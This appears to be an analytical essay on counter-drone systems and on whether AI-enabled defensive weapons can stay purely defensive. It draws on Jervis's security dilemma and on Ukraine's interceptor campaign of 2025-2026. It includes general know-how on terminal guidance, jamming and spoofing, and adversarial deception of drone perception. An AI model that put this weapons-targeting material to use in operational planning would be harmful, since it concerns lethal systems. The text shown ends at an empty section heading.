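# Counter-autonomy systems and whether defensive AI can be kept purely defensive

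## What counter-autonomy systems do and what "purely defensive" can mean

Counter-autonomy systems are the sensors, software and weapons that armed forces and police use against machines that steer themselves, mainly drones. They grew out of counter-drone systems, which are designed to find and stop drones of any kind, including those a human pilot flies by radio. Engineers now use AI in both to pick out a drone in noisy radar data, identify it and, increasingly, steer a weapon into it. Governments and manufacturers usually describe these systems as defensive, but it is less clear whether anyone can keep them purely defensive, because the weapon that stops a drone is often very similar to the drone itself.

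One example is the Sting, a cheap interceptor drone from the Ukrainian volunteer group Wild Hornets that chases and destroys other drones in flight. Its usual target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes when it reaches its target and that Russia now mass-produces. According to DroneXL's *Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026), the version that the brigade was using in May 2026 was a $2,000 quadcopter flown by a pilot in goggles, with a thermal camera and a button to set off the charge.

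Almost all of that also describes a first-person-view (FPV) attack drone, the kind that both armies fly into trenches and trucks. Wild Hornets specialises in FPV drones, and Grey Dynamics' *Sting* describes the interceptor as a quadcopter with a dome on top for the camera and the warhead. The main difference is speed, as an ordinary FPV drone reaches about 120 km/h and cannot catch a Shahed. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) labels the Sting an "FPV loitering munition/interceptor drone". A loitering munition is a weapon that circles until its operator finds something to hit. Designers also turn attack weapons into interceptors. Militarnyi's *Rebels Gain Access to Secret Russian UBB-M Interceptor Project* (August 2026) described a Russian company's plan to do this with an existing munition.

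### How a defender stops a drone

Someone has to detect the drone, identify it, decide what to do about it, and then bring it down or turn it away.

*Breaking the Shield* (Kallenborn and Plichta, 2024) compares four kinds of sensor for detecting drones. Radar picks up most drones at long range but has trouble with those flying close to the ground. Radio-frequency scanners are cheaper and can locate a drone before take-off if it is already transmitting, but they have limited range and can follow only a limited number of targets at once. Microphones work well against underwater drones but less well against aircraft, because they give a poor idea of position and speed. Cameras need a clear line of sight and provide little information about distance or numbers. Machine learning helps mostly with the raw signal. *Will the Drone Always Get Through* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) explains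 that it extracts weaker echoes from the noise and discards the returns from birds, trees and buildings.

Identification means working out what type of drone it is, how many there are and whose they are. Image-recognition software can do part of this, but its training data limits its accuracy. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* gives the example of software that recognises a tank in plain view on a sunny day but fails in fog, or when a tree hides half the vehicle. In drone defence, the most serious mistake is probably confusing the enemy's quadcopter with one's own, since both sides buy similar parts.

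The decision whether to fire comes next, and the time available for it is shrinking. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, which is barely enough for a person to confirm what the software proposes. Close-in guns on warships and active protection systems on tanks already engage incoming projectiles automatically, without human confirmation.

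A defender can stop a drone by soft kill, which doesn't physically destroy it, or by hard kill. Soft kill is mostly jamming, which drowns out the drone's link to its pilot or to navigation satellites, and spoofing, which feeds it false satellite signals so that it misses, crashes or hits its own side. In 2017 the US Air Force paid about $30,000 apiece for portable jammers. Hard kill uses guns, missiles, interceptor drones, lasers or microwaves. A laser has to stay on the target for several seconds, and rain or smoke weakens it. A microwave weapon has a wider beam and can disable several drones at once, but only at short range. Missiles are effective, but good ones often cost far more than the drone.

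In hard kill, AI matters most in terminal guidance, the steering in the last seconds before impact. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the same two authors explain that the pilot of an attack drone picks a target and the drone keeps matching its camera image against that choice, so it can finish the dive even if jamming cuts the link. The Ukrainian state incubator Brave1 is working on terminal guidance and target recognition for interceptors too. Terminal guidance has much the same job in attack drones and interceptors, which is to keep an object in the frame and fly into it.

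Kallenborn and Plichta also list attacks on airfields, stores, factories and operators before the drones take off as a drone defence. Some NATO officials would rather concentrate on these attacks than on any particular device. The United States took this approach in January 2024, when it tried to stop drones by launching an air raid on another country, striking 28 sites in Yemen linked to the Houthi missile and drone programme.

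### Drones without a pilot or a radio link

Jamming works only if there is a signal to jam. A drone that navigates by inertial sensors and terrain maps and identifies its target by camera may need no radio. Some drones fly home when they lose contact with their controller, but home-made and future models may not. Kallenborn and Plichta expect autonomy to push defenders toward physical weapons, which are harder to use away from the battlefield. They ask whether the Secret Service would shoot down a suspicious drone over the crowd at a political speech.

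Counter-autonomy adds the option of attacking the software a machine uses to perceive and decide. Researchers in China once used a few small stickers to make a Tesla on autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. The same approach might make a drone crash, overlook its target or attack its operators. Swarms could be especially vulnerable, since an error planted in one drone might spread to the rest. In 2024 such attacks were still mostly a future possibility, and most drone defences in the field were jammers. The Tesla trick worked only from a particular angle, a military drone would probably carry several sensors, and the defender needs to know precisely how the enemy's software works.

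Deception of this kind can redirect an attack onto other victims. Kallenborn and Plichta give the example of someone who paints a tank on the side of a school bus, lets an autonomous drone destroy it, and uses the attack as propaganda. In a milder case, the deceived weapon fires on the army that launched it. The defender is then using the attacker's machine as a weapon, and it becomes hard to say where defence stopped.

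### Defensive by design, in use, in effect

"Purely defensive" can mean at least three things. A system is defensive by design if it cannot attack, as with a microphone array that detects propeller noise. It is defensive in use if its owner fires it only at incoming weapons. It is defensive in effect if it neither helps its owner attack nor makes anyone else less secure.

A system can meet one standard and not another. A Sting quadcopter that destroys a Shahed above a Ukrainian city is defensive in use but not by design, because it could also attack a vehicle on the ground.

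The difference between use and effect is easier to see with Russian interceptors. Militarnyi's *Vampire Bomber Drone Fends Off Attack by Four Russian Interceptor Drones* (2026) reports that four Russian FPV interceptors attacked a Ukrainian Vampire bomber drone during a combat mission in December 2026, and that the bomber escaped. The interceptors were doing what they were built for, and a Russian commander could fairly call them defensive in use. But they were protecting an invading army, and each bomber they bring down makes it easier for that army to hold or take ground.

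Moving the launcher can also change whether an interceptor is purely defensive. In September 2026, Wild Hornets said it had integrated its Sting interceptors with the MAGURA V11, a Ukrainian sea drone, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Wild Hornets' Sting interceptors integrated with MAGURA V11*. The same interceptor can guard a harbour or escort the boat toward an enemy coast.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

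The effect standard comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who asked in 1978 when one state can protect itself without frightening others. The usual obstacle is the security dilemma, in which measures that make one state safer make its neighbours less safe, and they arm in turn, even if nobody wants a war. Jervis argued that the strength of this dilemma depends on two things.

One is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to defend one's own. He split this into two questions. The first is whether a state needs more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of the rival's attacking forces, and the second is whether striking first is an advantage. The answer to the first determines whether an arms race dies down. Suppose a state must spend r dollars to cancel one extra dollar of its rival's forces,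 the rival then answers that spending at the same rate, and so on. Total spending is 1 + r + r² + ..., which settles at 1/(1 − r) when r is below one. At r = 0.5, the first extra dollar leads to two dollars of spending in total. At r = 1 or above, spending grows without limit. The numbers are only illustrative, but they follow his reasoning that when defence has the advantage, each reaction is smaller than the one that provoked it.

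The other question is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy, an aggressor has to reveal itself by buying offensive weapons before it attacks, and governments can agree to ban those weapons. Jervis thought this mattered even more than the balance between offence and defence, because a defensive advantage only eases the security dilemma, while a clear distinction between weapons nearly abolishes it.

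Put together, the two variables give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis rewards whoever moves first. | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be reasonably safe at once. Jervis thought most of history looked like this. |
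| **Others can tell them apart** | No dilemma, because a state can arm without threatening anyone. Aggression is still possible, but preparations for it give warning. | Doubly stable. |

Jervis thought that Europe's behaviour before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, but that its actual technology put it in the doubly stable one. Its leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage, and they raced and mobilised accordingly. A mistaken belief about a new weapon can therefore do damage by itself, which is a good reason to check the widespread belief that drones favour attack.

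### Whether weapons have a nature at all

The standard objection to Jervis is that there is no distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". France's foreign minister similarly argued that any weapon can serve either purpose, so one can examine only the intentions of the country that holds it. Later critics of offence-defence theory, including Jack Levy, John Mearsheimer and Keir Lieber, have made the same objection.

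Jervis agreed that no simple, unambiguous definition is available, and he gave one of the best counterexamples himself. Anti-aircraft weapons look defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. Even forts can fail the effect standard. Jervis cites Churchill's account of the German foreign minister saying in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could no longer enter Germany, and would change their policies. The forts could not move or attack anyone, but they still gave Germany more freedom to act in the east.

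Jervis replied that the distinction still holds for clear cases even though some weapons are hard to classify. Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, had made the same point at the time, and Jervis added a workable standard. A purely defensive weapon is one that can keep the enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. Fixed guns, fortifications and warning systems meet this standard, while tanks and heavy mobile artillery clearly do not. For weapons in between, one can still ask whether they are more useful in attack or in defence. Calcara and colleagues defend the distinction similarly for air warfare. They accept the objection in general but argue that an integrated air defence network and a long-range heavy bomber have very different functions.

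That reply is convincing for bombers and radar networks, but much less so for the Sting. Jervis found the category of limited mobility "unfortunately ambiguous", and the Sting, a short-range quadcopter that travels with the troops or on a boat, clearly belongs in it.

AI adds a difficulty that Jervis had no reason to consider in 1978. The warning he described depends on attackers having to buy weapons that are slow to acquire and hard to hide. If an interceptor differs from an attack drone partly in the software that picks the target, outsiders cannot see that part of the difference by looking at the weapon, and its owner might change it quickly. The best evidence of how readily armies make that kind of change is the record of older air-defence weapons being fired at ground targets.

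### A test of the belief that drones favour attack

The balance between offense and defense is easier to study than the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, because researchers can ask whether a new technology makes attacking easier without first sorting weapons into the two categories. Calcara and colleagues complain that writers on drones had mostly assumed the answer, and they set out to test it.

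The study covered only armed drones with a take-off weight above 600 kg, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2. Its technical measure was whether a drone got better at entering airspace protected by modern, integrated air defences. This depended mainly on the distance at which radar can detect the drone, which determines how long the defender has to react. The study also distinguished two sizes of effect. If a new technology cuts the detection distance from 300 km to 200 km, attacking becomes easier, but the defender still has time to react. If it cuts the distance from 130 km to 30 km, the defender may have no time, and attack becomes easier than defence.

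They then went through the features that supposedly make drones hard to stop, using the literature on radar engineering.

Size turned out to matter little for detection. These drones are not small, and a Reaper's wingspan is 20 metres, about twice that of an F-16 fighter. Detection range also depends only weakly on the strength of the radar echo. In the standard radar equation, range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects. Halving the cross-section therefore shortens the range by only about 15 per cent, and removing 99 per cent of it still leaves about a third of the range. Designers of stealth aircraft therefore aim for reductions of a thousandfold or more.

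Low flight helps the attacker. A ground radar can detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 km from more than 400 km away, but one at 200 metres from only about 80 km. But other aircraft have flown low to avoid radar since the Second World War. Putting the radar on a mast, hill or plane recovers much of the lost range, and ordinary guns can reach a low drone. Slow flight also helps because radars filter out slow objects, though operators can change the filters.

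For future drones, the authors examined stealth and saturation (sending more drones than the defender can engage). Stealth is expensive and demanding, so it removes the low cost that made drones attractive. They were more cautious about saturation, writing that mass "might very well yield an offensive advantage", but that defenders can also have mass, through rapid-fire guns, microwaves and jammers, and nobody should take the attacker's success for granted.

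The evidence from wars mostly fits. In Libya in 2019, one faction flew Chinese-made drones almost unopposed until Turkey brought in two batteries of HAWK anti-aircraft missiles for the other side, which quickly shot them down. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan's Turkish drones wrecked Armenian forces, but the Armenian air defences were obsolete and Turkish jammers had blinded their radars. Early in the 2022 invasion, Russia shot down eight or nine of the roughly 20 TB2s that Ukraine reportedly had. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), a companion article by the same four scholars and Raffaele Marchetti, examines Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh in detail and concludes that drones do not by themselves have revolutionary effects.

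The main exception is the September 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's Aramco oil facilities, in which drones and missiles got past expensive defences. The paper suggests that the Patriot radars there were the wrong kind for low-flying targets and allegedly pointed in one direction.

That may well be right, but it points to a weakness in the wartime evidence, because every drone success is attributed to a defence that was old, incomplete or facing the wrong way. The finding applies only to states that have modern, integrated air defences and run them properly, and many states do not. The radar analysis is stronger evidence than the case studies because it does not depend on explaining away the losses.

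The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counts about 56,700 Russian air attacks on Ukraine in 2025, more than four times the number in 2024, with long-range drones making up 96 per cent. Ukraine's interception rate for those drones fell from 98 per cent in February to as low as 80 per cent in October. Re: Russia puts average launches at about 115 a day in the first half of 2025, about 180 in the second half and 240 in March and April 2026. Very roughly, the number of drones getting through rose from two a day (2 per cent of 115) to 36 (20 per cent of 180). This estimate combines half-year launch averages with single-month interception rates, so only the order of magnitude means much. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* describes the Russian campaign as an attempt to saturate Ukraine's defences.

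None of this contradicts the 2022 study within the scope it set. A Shahed weighs around 200 kg, well under the 600 kg threshold, and even in the worst month Ukraine stopped four out of five. But the study excluded smaller drones on the ground that their short range and light payload made them matter only tactically. That reason does not fit a small drone that hits cities hundreds of kilometres behind the front. The study also did not measure the balance by what each side spends, because such comparisons have known problems. Jervis's question about money is the one mass attacks make most pressing, and Ukraine built its cheap interceptors to address it.

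## Interceptor drones over Ukraine, 2025 to 2026

Ukraine responded to the mass drone attacks of 2025 with very large numbers of interceptor drones. The best known are the Sting and the P1-Sun, the latter made by the Ukrainian company Skyfall. In the first half of 2026 the interceptors worked well enough that Russia changed the kind of drone it sent.

The campaign is probably the best available evidence on Jervis's question about money, because both armies use up thousands of cheap drones a month and Ukraine publishes many figures. But almost all of those figures come from its government and armed forces, which have an interest in reporting success. Independent monitors rely largely on the Air Force's daily reports, so they could miss a systematic error in them.

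### One interception, step by step

A radar picks up the incoming Shahed, and command software shows its position, height and course to a crew waiting near its path. Each crew covers only a small area. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), a survey of the air war by the analyst Justin Bronk, explains that Ukraine compensated for this by stationing crews in great depth behind the border and the front line. These belts of cheap weapons, including interceptors, guns and shoulder-fired missiles, now destroy most of the attack drones that Ukraine shoots down.

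The crew then launches a Sting or a P1-Sun, a quadcopter that takes off vertically and tips forward to fly nose first. The pilot sees through its camera while a colleague reads the radar screen and calls out where the target is heading. Interceptors are small and don't fly far. The JetKiller, a faster version of the P1-Sun, has a range of 30 km, flies for at most 15 minutes and carries up to 500 grams, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV* (2026).

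Radar can guide the interceptor to the right area, but it is rarely precise enough to guide it into a target with a wingspan of about 2.5 metres. The pilot therefore searches with a thermal camera, which shows the Shahed's hot engine against the cold air. After checking that the target is a Shahed and not a Ukrainian aircraft, the pilot gets behind it and closes in.

Pilots fly simpler models, such as the 5th Assault Brigade's Stings, by hand all the way to the target. On models with terminal guidance, the pilot locks on by marking the target on the screen, and image-recognition software steers the drone from there.

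Interceptor software probably steers by something similar to proportional navigation, a rule long used in guided missiles. If the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. Under this rule, the interceptor therefore turns whenever that direction changes, and turns harder the faster it changes. Pointing straight at a moving target works badly because the interceptor ends up trailing behind it. The sideways acceleration is N × V × ω, where V is the closing speed, ω is how fast the direction to the target is rotating, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. A camera is good at measuring ω, which is the target's drift across the picture after the software subtracts the interceptor's own turning.

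A typical division of labour looks like this:

| Step | What a person does | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Radar cue | Assigns the target to a crew | Separates the drone from the noise and tracks it |
| Launch | Decides to launch | Keeps the interceptor stable |
| Approach | Steers, with a colleague reading the radar | Little, except on the more automated models |
| Search | Finds the target on the thermal camera and identifies it | May highlight likely targets |
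| Lock-on | Chooses the target | Follows it from frame to frame |
| Impact | May break off or set off the charge | Steers the last seconds, if the model has terminal guidance |

Developers are moving work from the middle column to the right-hand one. Bogapov's *ШI-перехоплення* ("AI interception", 2026) reports that a system from the Brave1 incubator automates 95 per cent of a Shahed interception and has passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region. That figure is hard to interpret because choosing the target takes a person a second or two, so it could easily be part of the remaining 5 per cent and still be the most important decision.

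### Fast targets and head-on interceptions

An interceptor can catch a drone from behind only if it is faster. Russia's propeller-driven version of the Shahed, the Geran-2, reaches about 185 km/h, while the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 can reach 500 and 600 km/h, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). At its top speed of 370 km/h, a JetKiller interceptor gains on a Geran-2 by about 51 metres a second and closes a one-kilometre gap in about 20 seconds, but it cannot catch a Geran-4 from behind if the Geran-4 is flying at full speed.

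The defender also has less time against a Geran-4, which at full speed crosses 30 km in less than four minutes, compared with nearly ten for a Geran-2. *British-Ukrainian interceptor 'Griffen' successfully intercepts Russian kamikaze drone* (sUAS News, 2026) describes the jet-powered Griffen, which the British-Ukrainian company Firebolt Engineering built for this problem. In its first success, though, the Griffen shot down a slow Geran-2.

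Skyfall told Rozouvan that the JetKiller strikes the jets once they slow down, because they can't sustain their top speed of around 400 km/h without running out of fuel. This tactic works only if a jet slows down near a crew.

Another approach is to meet the jet head-on, so the interceptor doesn't need to be faster. On 8 December 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced that an AI-guided interceptor had brought down a Geran-5 this way, using a system from the American-Ukrainian company Perennial Autonomy. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) explains that the software has to detect and track the target, predict where the two aircraft will meet, and correct the course in the last seconds, all faster than any human operator currently can.

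An interceptor at 370 km/h and a Geran-5 at 600 km/h approach each other head-on at about 270 metres a second. Assuming the camera recognises the target at 500 metres, less than two seconds remain before they meet. In a tail chase after a Geran-2, closing the same distance takes about ten seconds. Reaction time and video delay take up a good part of a second, which a pilot can tolerate in ten seconds but not in two. A pilot who misses in a tail chase can also try again, but the interceptor is too slow to catch a jet that has passed it.

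This is the clearest case of AI giving an interceptor a new ability instead of just saving the pilot effort. The public evidence for it is one successful engagement, which doesn't establish a success rate. The announcements did not give the date, place, unit or interceptor model, and the footage came from the developer. Brave1 says that two developers in its network are working on head-on interception and that seven manufacturers are building terminal guidance for targets faster than 400 km/h.

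In head-on interception, human control also has to come earlier, because nobody can confirm a target in two seconds. The person has to decide when the crew launches or when it hands the target over to the software.

### The results up to May 2026

In February 2026, Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the Air Force's unmanned air-defence systems, said that interceptors accounted for 30 per cent of all drones destroyed over Ukraine. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) quotes him rounding this up to every third drone. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said that interceptors made more than 70 per cent of the Shahed kills over Kyiv and its outskirts that month (Ukrinform, *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*).

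Cherevashenko's figure covers enemy drones of every type across the country, while Syrskyi's covers only Shaheds around one heavily defended city. Neither measures how many drones got through, because the interceptors' share of kills also rises when other weapons do badly. In the same winter, the Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* (2026) reported that bad weather was keeping interceptors on the ground. Syrskyi also mentioned difficult weather and a shortage of weapons. His figure and the newspaper's report are compatible if the interceptors flew less than planned and other defences did even worse.

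Published success rates for interceptors probably overstate the chance that a launched interceptor destroys a drone. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a "mission success rate" above 60 per cent, and UNITED24 Media attributes an average of 68 per cent to President Volodymyr Zelensky. But C-UAS Hub reported Syrskyi's totals for February as about 6,300 sorties and more than 1,500 drones destroyed, or roughly one kill for every four flights. The weather was poor that month, and the higher rates may leave out flights that never found a target.

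Production grew faster than use. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, or about 274 a day, and the council says that more than 20 companies now work on them and that capacity has since grown eightfold. That fits Zelensky's statement in March 2026, which the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung cites, that Ukrainian companies could build 2,000 interceptors a day. February's 6,300 sorties come to 225 a day. Some interceptors went into stock, and capacity is not the same as output. Still, the gap suggests that trained crews, radar coverage, money or flying weather limited Ukraine that winter far more than factory capacity did.

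Kills rose through the spring. Khomenko (2026), in *Ukraine Shot Down 2,300+ Russian Targets in a Month*, reports more than 2,300 in March, up 55 per cent from February. Khomenko credits them to air defence as a whole, but the figure is almost certainly for interceptors alone, because a 55 per cent rise from their 1,500 kills in February would be 2,325. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, write that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. That is more likely one month's kills than a running total, since February and March alone come to about 3,800.

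Overall interception rates improved at the same time. Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) lists the Defence Ministry's rates as 80.2 per cent in December 2025, 82.5 in January, 85.6 in February and 89.9 in March. These rates seem to include missiles. In March, Russia launched 6,462 one-way attack drones, a record at the time. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's count of places hit fell from 979 in October to 515 in March. In May, Russia sent nearly 7,500 drones and the interception rate peaked at around 95 per cent, according to the Kyiv Independent.

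Interceptors were only partly responsible for this success, because guns, jamming and aircraft still accounted for most of the kills in February. Ukraine had also done better than 95 per cent before, stopping 98 per cent of long-range drones in February 2025, when it had few interceptors but Russia was launching far fewer drones. From December to May the rate rose as the attacks grew, whereas it would have fallen if the defence had been saturated.

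### What a kill costs

The cost of a kill is the price of the weapon divided by its success rate. If an interceptor costs $4,000 and destroys its target 60 per cent of the time, a kill costs about $6,700. The cost-exchange ratio is the cost of a kill divided by the price of the target, and the defender spends less than the attacker when the ratio is below one. The break-even success rate is therefore the interceptor's price divided by the target's price.

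Air Force Times gives prices of $3,000 to $5,000 for an interceptor, slightly over $1 million for a missile from the NASAMS air-defence system and over $3 million for a Patriot missile. It cites CSIS for the price of a Shahed, which can be as little as $35,000. At those prices, if 11 per cent of $4,000 interceptors bring down a Shahed, the interceptors used cost about as much as the Shaheds destroyed. The table compares the weapons, generously assuming that every missile hits.

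| Weapon | Price | Success rate | Cost per kill | Ratio against a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor, Zelensky's average | $4,000 | 68% | $5,900 | 0.17 |
| Interceptor, security council's minimum | $4,000 | 60% | $6,700 | 0.19 |
| Interceptor, February's kills per sortie | $4,000 | 24% | $16,800 | 0.48 |
| NASAMS missile | $1 million | 100% | $1 million | 29 |
| Patriot missile | $3 million | 100% | $3 million | 86 |

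The 24 per cent row assumes that the crew loses the interceptor on every flight. That is too pessimistic for models that can land again if they find nothing, but even under that assumption the ratio stays below one half. A Patriot can't break even at any success rate, as it would have to bring down 86 Shaheds with one shot.

The price of a Shahed is uncertain. UNITED24 Media says it can exceed $100,000, and at $100,000 the interceptor's break-even rate would fall to 4 per cent. But Russia also mixes cheap unarmed decoys into its attacks, and even at the 60 per cent success rate, a decoy that costs less than $6,700 to build costs more to shoot down.

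The arithmetic leaves out at least three things, and two of them are large.

- **Damage.** The defender doesn't care only about the attacker's bill. Firing makes sense when the success rate times the damage the drone would otherwise do exceeds the price of the shot. A Patriot at 86 to 1 can still be a good decision if the drone is heading for a power station or a block of flats.
- **Crews and radars.** Bronk describes these cheap defences as sustainable but demanding in personnel, since they have to be dense and deep to work. Most crews see no target on a given night, and Ukraine still has to pay and equip them. Every $10 million a month of such costs, spread over February's 1,500 kills, adds about $6,700 per kill, which doubles the cost at a 60 per cent success rate.
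- **Scarcity.** Patriot missiles are short as well as expensive, and they are one of Ukraine's few defences against ballistic missiles. UNITED24 Media makes the sensible point that interceptors preserve missile systems and don't replace them.

Against jet-powered drones, an interceptor's price matters less than whether it can reach the target. If a Geran-4 costs $100,000, a round number used only for illustration, a $4,000 Sting would need to succeed only 4 per cent of the time to break even, but its success rate is close to zero if it can't catch the jet. A Patriot would cost 30 times as much as its target. The most Ukraine can pay for a new interceptor and still break even is the success rate times the target's price, which is $50,000 at a success rate of 50 per cent.

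A senior engineer on one of Ukraine's interceptor programmes told the Kyiv Independent that the faster prototypes cost little more than current models, while Russia's jet-powered drones cost much more than its propeller drones. If both claims are true, the cost-exchange ratio could become even better for Ukraine than before, once the new interceptors are available in large numbers.

### Russia's jet-powered drones

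Russia's answer, the Geran-4 drone, was first sighted in the summer of 2025 and went into serial production in January 2026, according to the *Ukraine Air War Monitor*, which Kyiv Dialogue publishes with the data analyst Marcus Welsch and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. It flies higher than earlier models and about three times faster than a Geran-2. It has a wide-angle camera for choosing targets, and its autonomous terminal guidance can keep tracking a target after the drone loses contact with its operator.

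Harasym and colleagues count around 350 jet-powered drones launched in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. In August, Ukraine's military intelligence estimated that Russia was building about 3,000 a month, and that jets had overtaken the Geran-2 in production. The jets' share of launches varied a lot from day to day. Rozouvan (2026), in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, cites an Air Force statement that propeller models were still the majority overall in August.

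Russia's monthly drone launches fell from nearly 7,500 in May to fewer than 5,000 in July. The monitor attributes the drop mainly to the switch in production to faster drones, which depend on costly jet engines from China.

Russia launched 15 per cent fewer long-range drones in July than in June, but more got through. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 90.1 to 86.8 per cent, and the number of drones it failed to stop rose from about 570 to about 640. The monitor says the lower rate led to 160 additional hits. That is 3.3 per cent of the 4,861 drones launched in July, so the comparison is with the number that would have got through at June's rate.

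Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026) reported that Skyfall acknowledged existing interceptors were too slow for the jets. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. But the Kyiv Independent's engineer says the jets appeared gradually enough to give designers warning, and that his team already had sufficiently fast prototypes. Both may be right, because the designers could have seen the jets coming before the ministries had ordered anything in bulk. If so, Ukraine lost its lead partly because procurement was slow, which a better-prepared defender could avoid.

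### Good days and monthly averages

Ukraine's record against the jets since then depends heavily on which figures are used. Zelensky said that Ukraine had stopped about 55 per cent of the 2,730 jets launched in September, according to Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports that on 30 September Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 jets in twelve hours, or 84 per cent. A week later, NV's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (2026) presented a lower figure as a record, based on the aviation expert Valerii Romanenko's count of 38 of 46.

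*Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports that a third of the jets evaded interception in October. Late that month, Ukraine's General Staff put the interception rate for the Geran-4 at nearly 60 per cent, and at 80 per cent in some attacks, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026). By the last week of November, the General Staff's weekly figure for jet Shaheds had reached 77 per cent, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). On 6 December the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 per cent or more.

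| Period | Jets stopped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September | about 55% | Fenbert |
| 30 September, 12 hours | 84% | NV |
| 7 October | 83% | NV |
| October | about 67% | Katola |
| Last week of November | 77% | Vivdych |
| Early December | at least 80% | Fenbert |

The improvement looks real, since the level that made headlines in September had become ordinary by December. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* (2026) cautions that the 55 and 80 per cent figures may cover different periods and use different methods. It also gives some support for the higher figure, reporting that Ukraine stopped 43 of 54 jet-powered drones, just under 80 per cent, on the night before Drapatyi spoke.

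But the number of jets getting through has hardly fallen. In September it was 45 per cent of 2,730, or about 1,230. For October, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jets intercepted by all methods combined. If those were two-thirds of the total, Russia launched about 4,000 and about 1,340 got through. In the last week of November Ukraine failed to shoot down 255, a rate of about 1,090 a month. The interception rate rose by 22 percentage points, but the number getting through fell by only about a tenth because Russia kept launching more. These are rough estimates from figures that officials did not design for comparison, and a jet that gets through doesn't necessarily hit anything.

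Jet-powered drones now cause most of the damage done by drones. About 70 other drones got through in that November week, so jets made up nearly four-fifths of the drones that got through. Drapatyi said that ordinary Shaheds were no longer a problem, with 95 to 100 per cent shot down depending on the weather. That is higher than Vivdych's 91 per cent, and much higher than the 70 per cent that Zelensky gave in late September for ordinary drones in large attacks. Drapatyi said that even 20 per cent of jets getting through was "a bloody awful situation".

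Ukraine also reached 80 per cent partly by expensive means. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters account for 40 per cent of kills of jet-powered drones, and that air-to-air missiles are in short supply. Bronk had warned in the summer that shooting down drones with fighters was using up flying hours and missiles at an unsustainable rate, although pilots were switching to cannon and cheap guided rockets where they could. The December rate therefore does not prove that cheap interceptors have solved the problem of jet-powered drones.

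### New interceptors and a borrowed satellite network

Ukraine officially brought its first jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, into service on 21 August. It reaches 600 km/h, and its crew can recover it if it finds no target. By October, Romanenko counted three types of interceptor in use against the jets, including a triangular one that flies at 700 km/h and appears to be a Wild Hornets design. Wild Hornets said on 4 December that it had finished the first stage of combat testing for a new interceptor against jets. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the president's office, said the remaining task was mass production and expected to be ready for the hardest part of the winter.

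Manufacturing interceptors is probably harder than designing them. Ukraine had proven designs for its first interceptors in 2025 but did not produce them at scale until 2026. Meanwhile, it is filling the gap with any weapon that can hit the targets, including gun turrets and a ground robot whose brigade says it shot down a jet on 23 November.

The crews also depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which Ukraine doesn't control. A crew in a field with no cable would need a service like it to receive a radar picture from elsewhere or to let a distant pilot fly the drone. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported in late October that recent restrictions on US satellite services had exposed this reliance, just as some units were reaching interception rates of around 80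 per cent. An ally can weaken the defence by restricting the link, much as an enemy could by jamming it. More onboard autonomy would reduce that dependence, which gives Ukraine a reason to automate besides speed.

### How long the defence kept its lead

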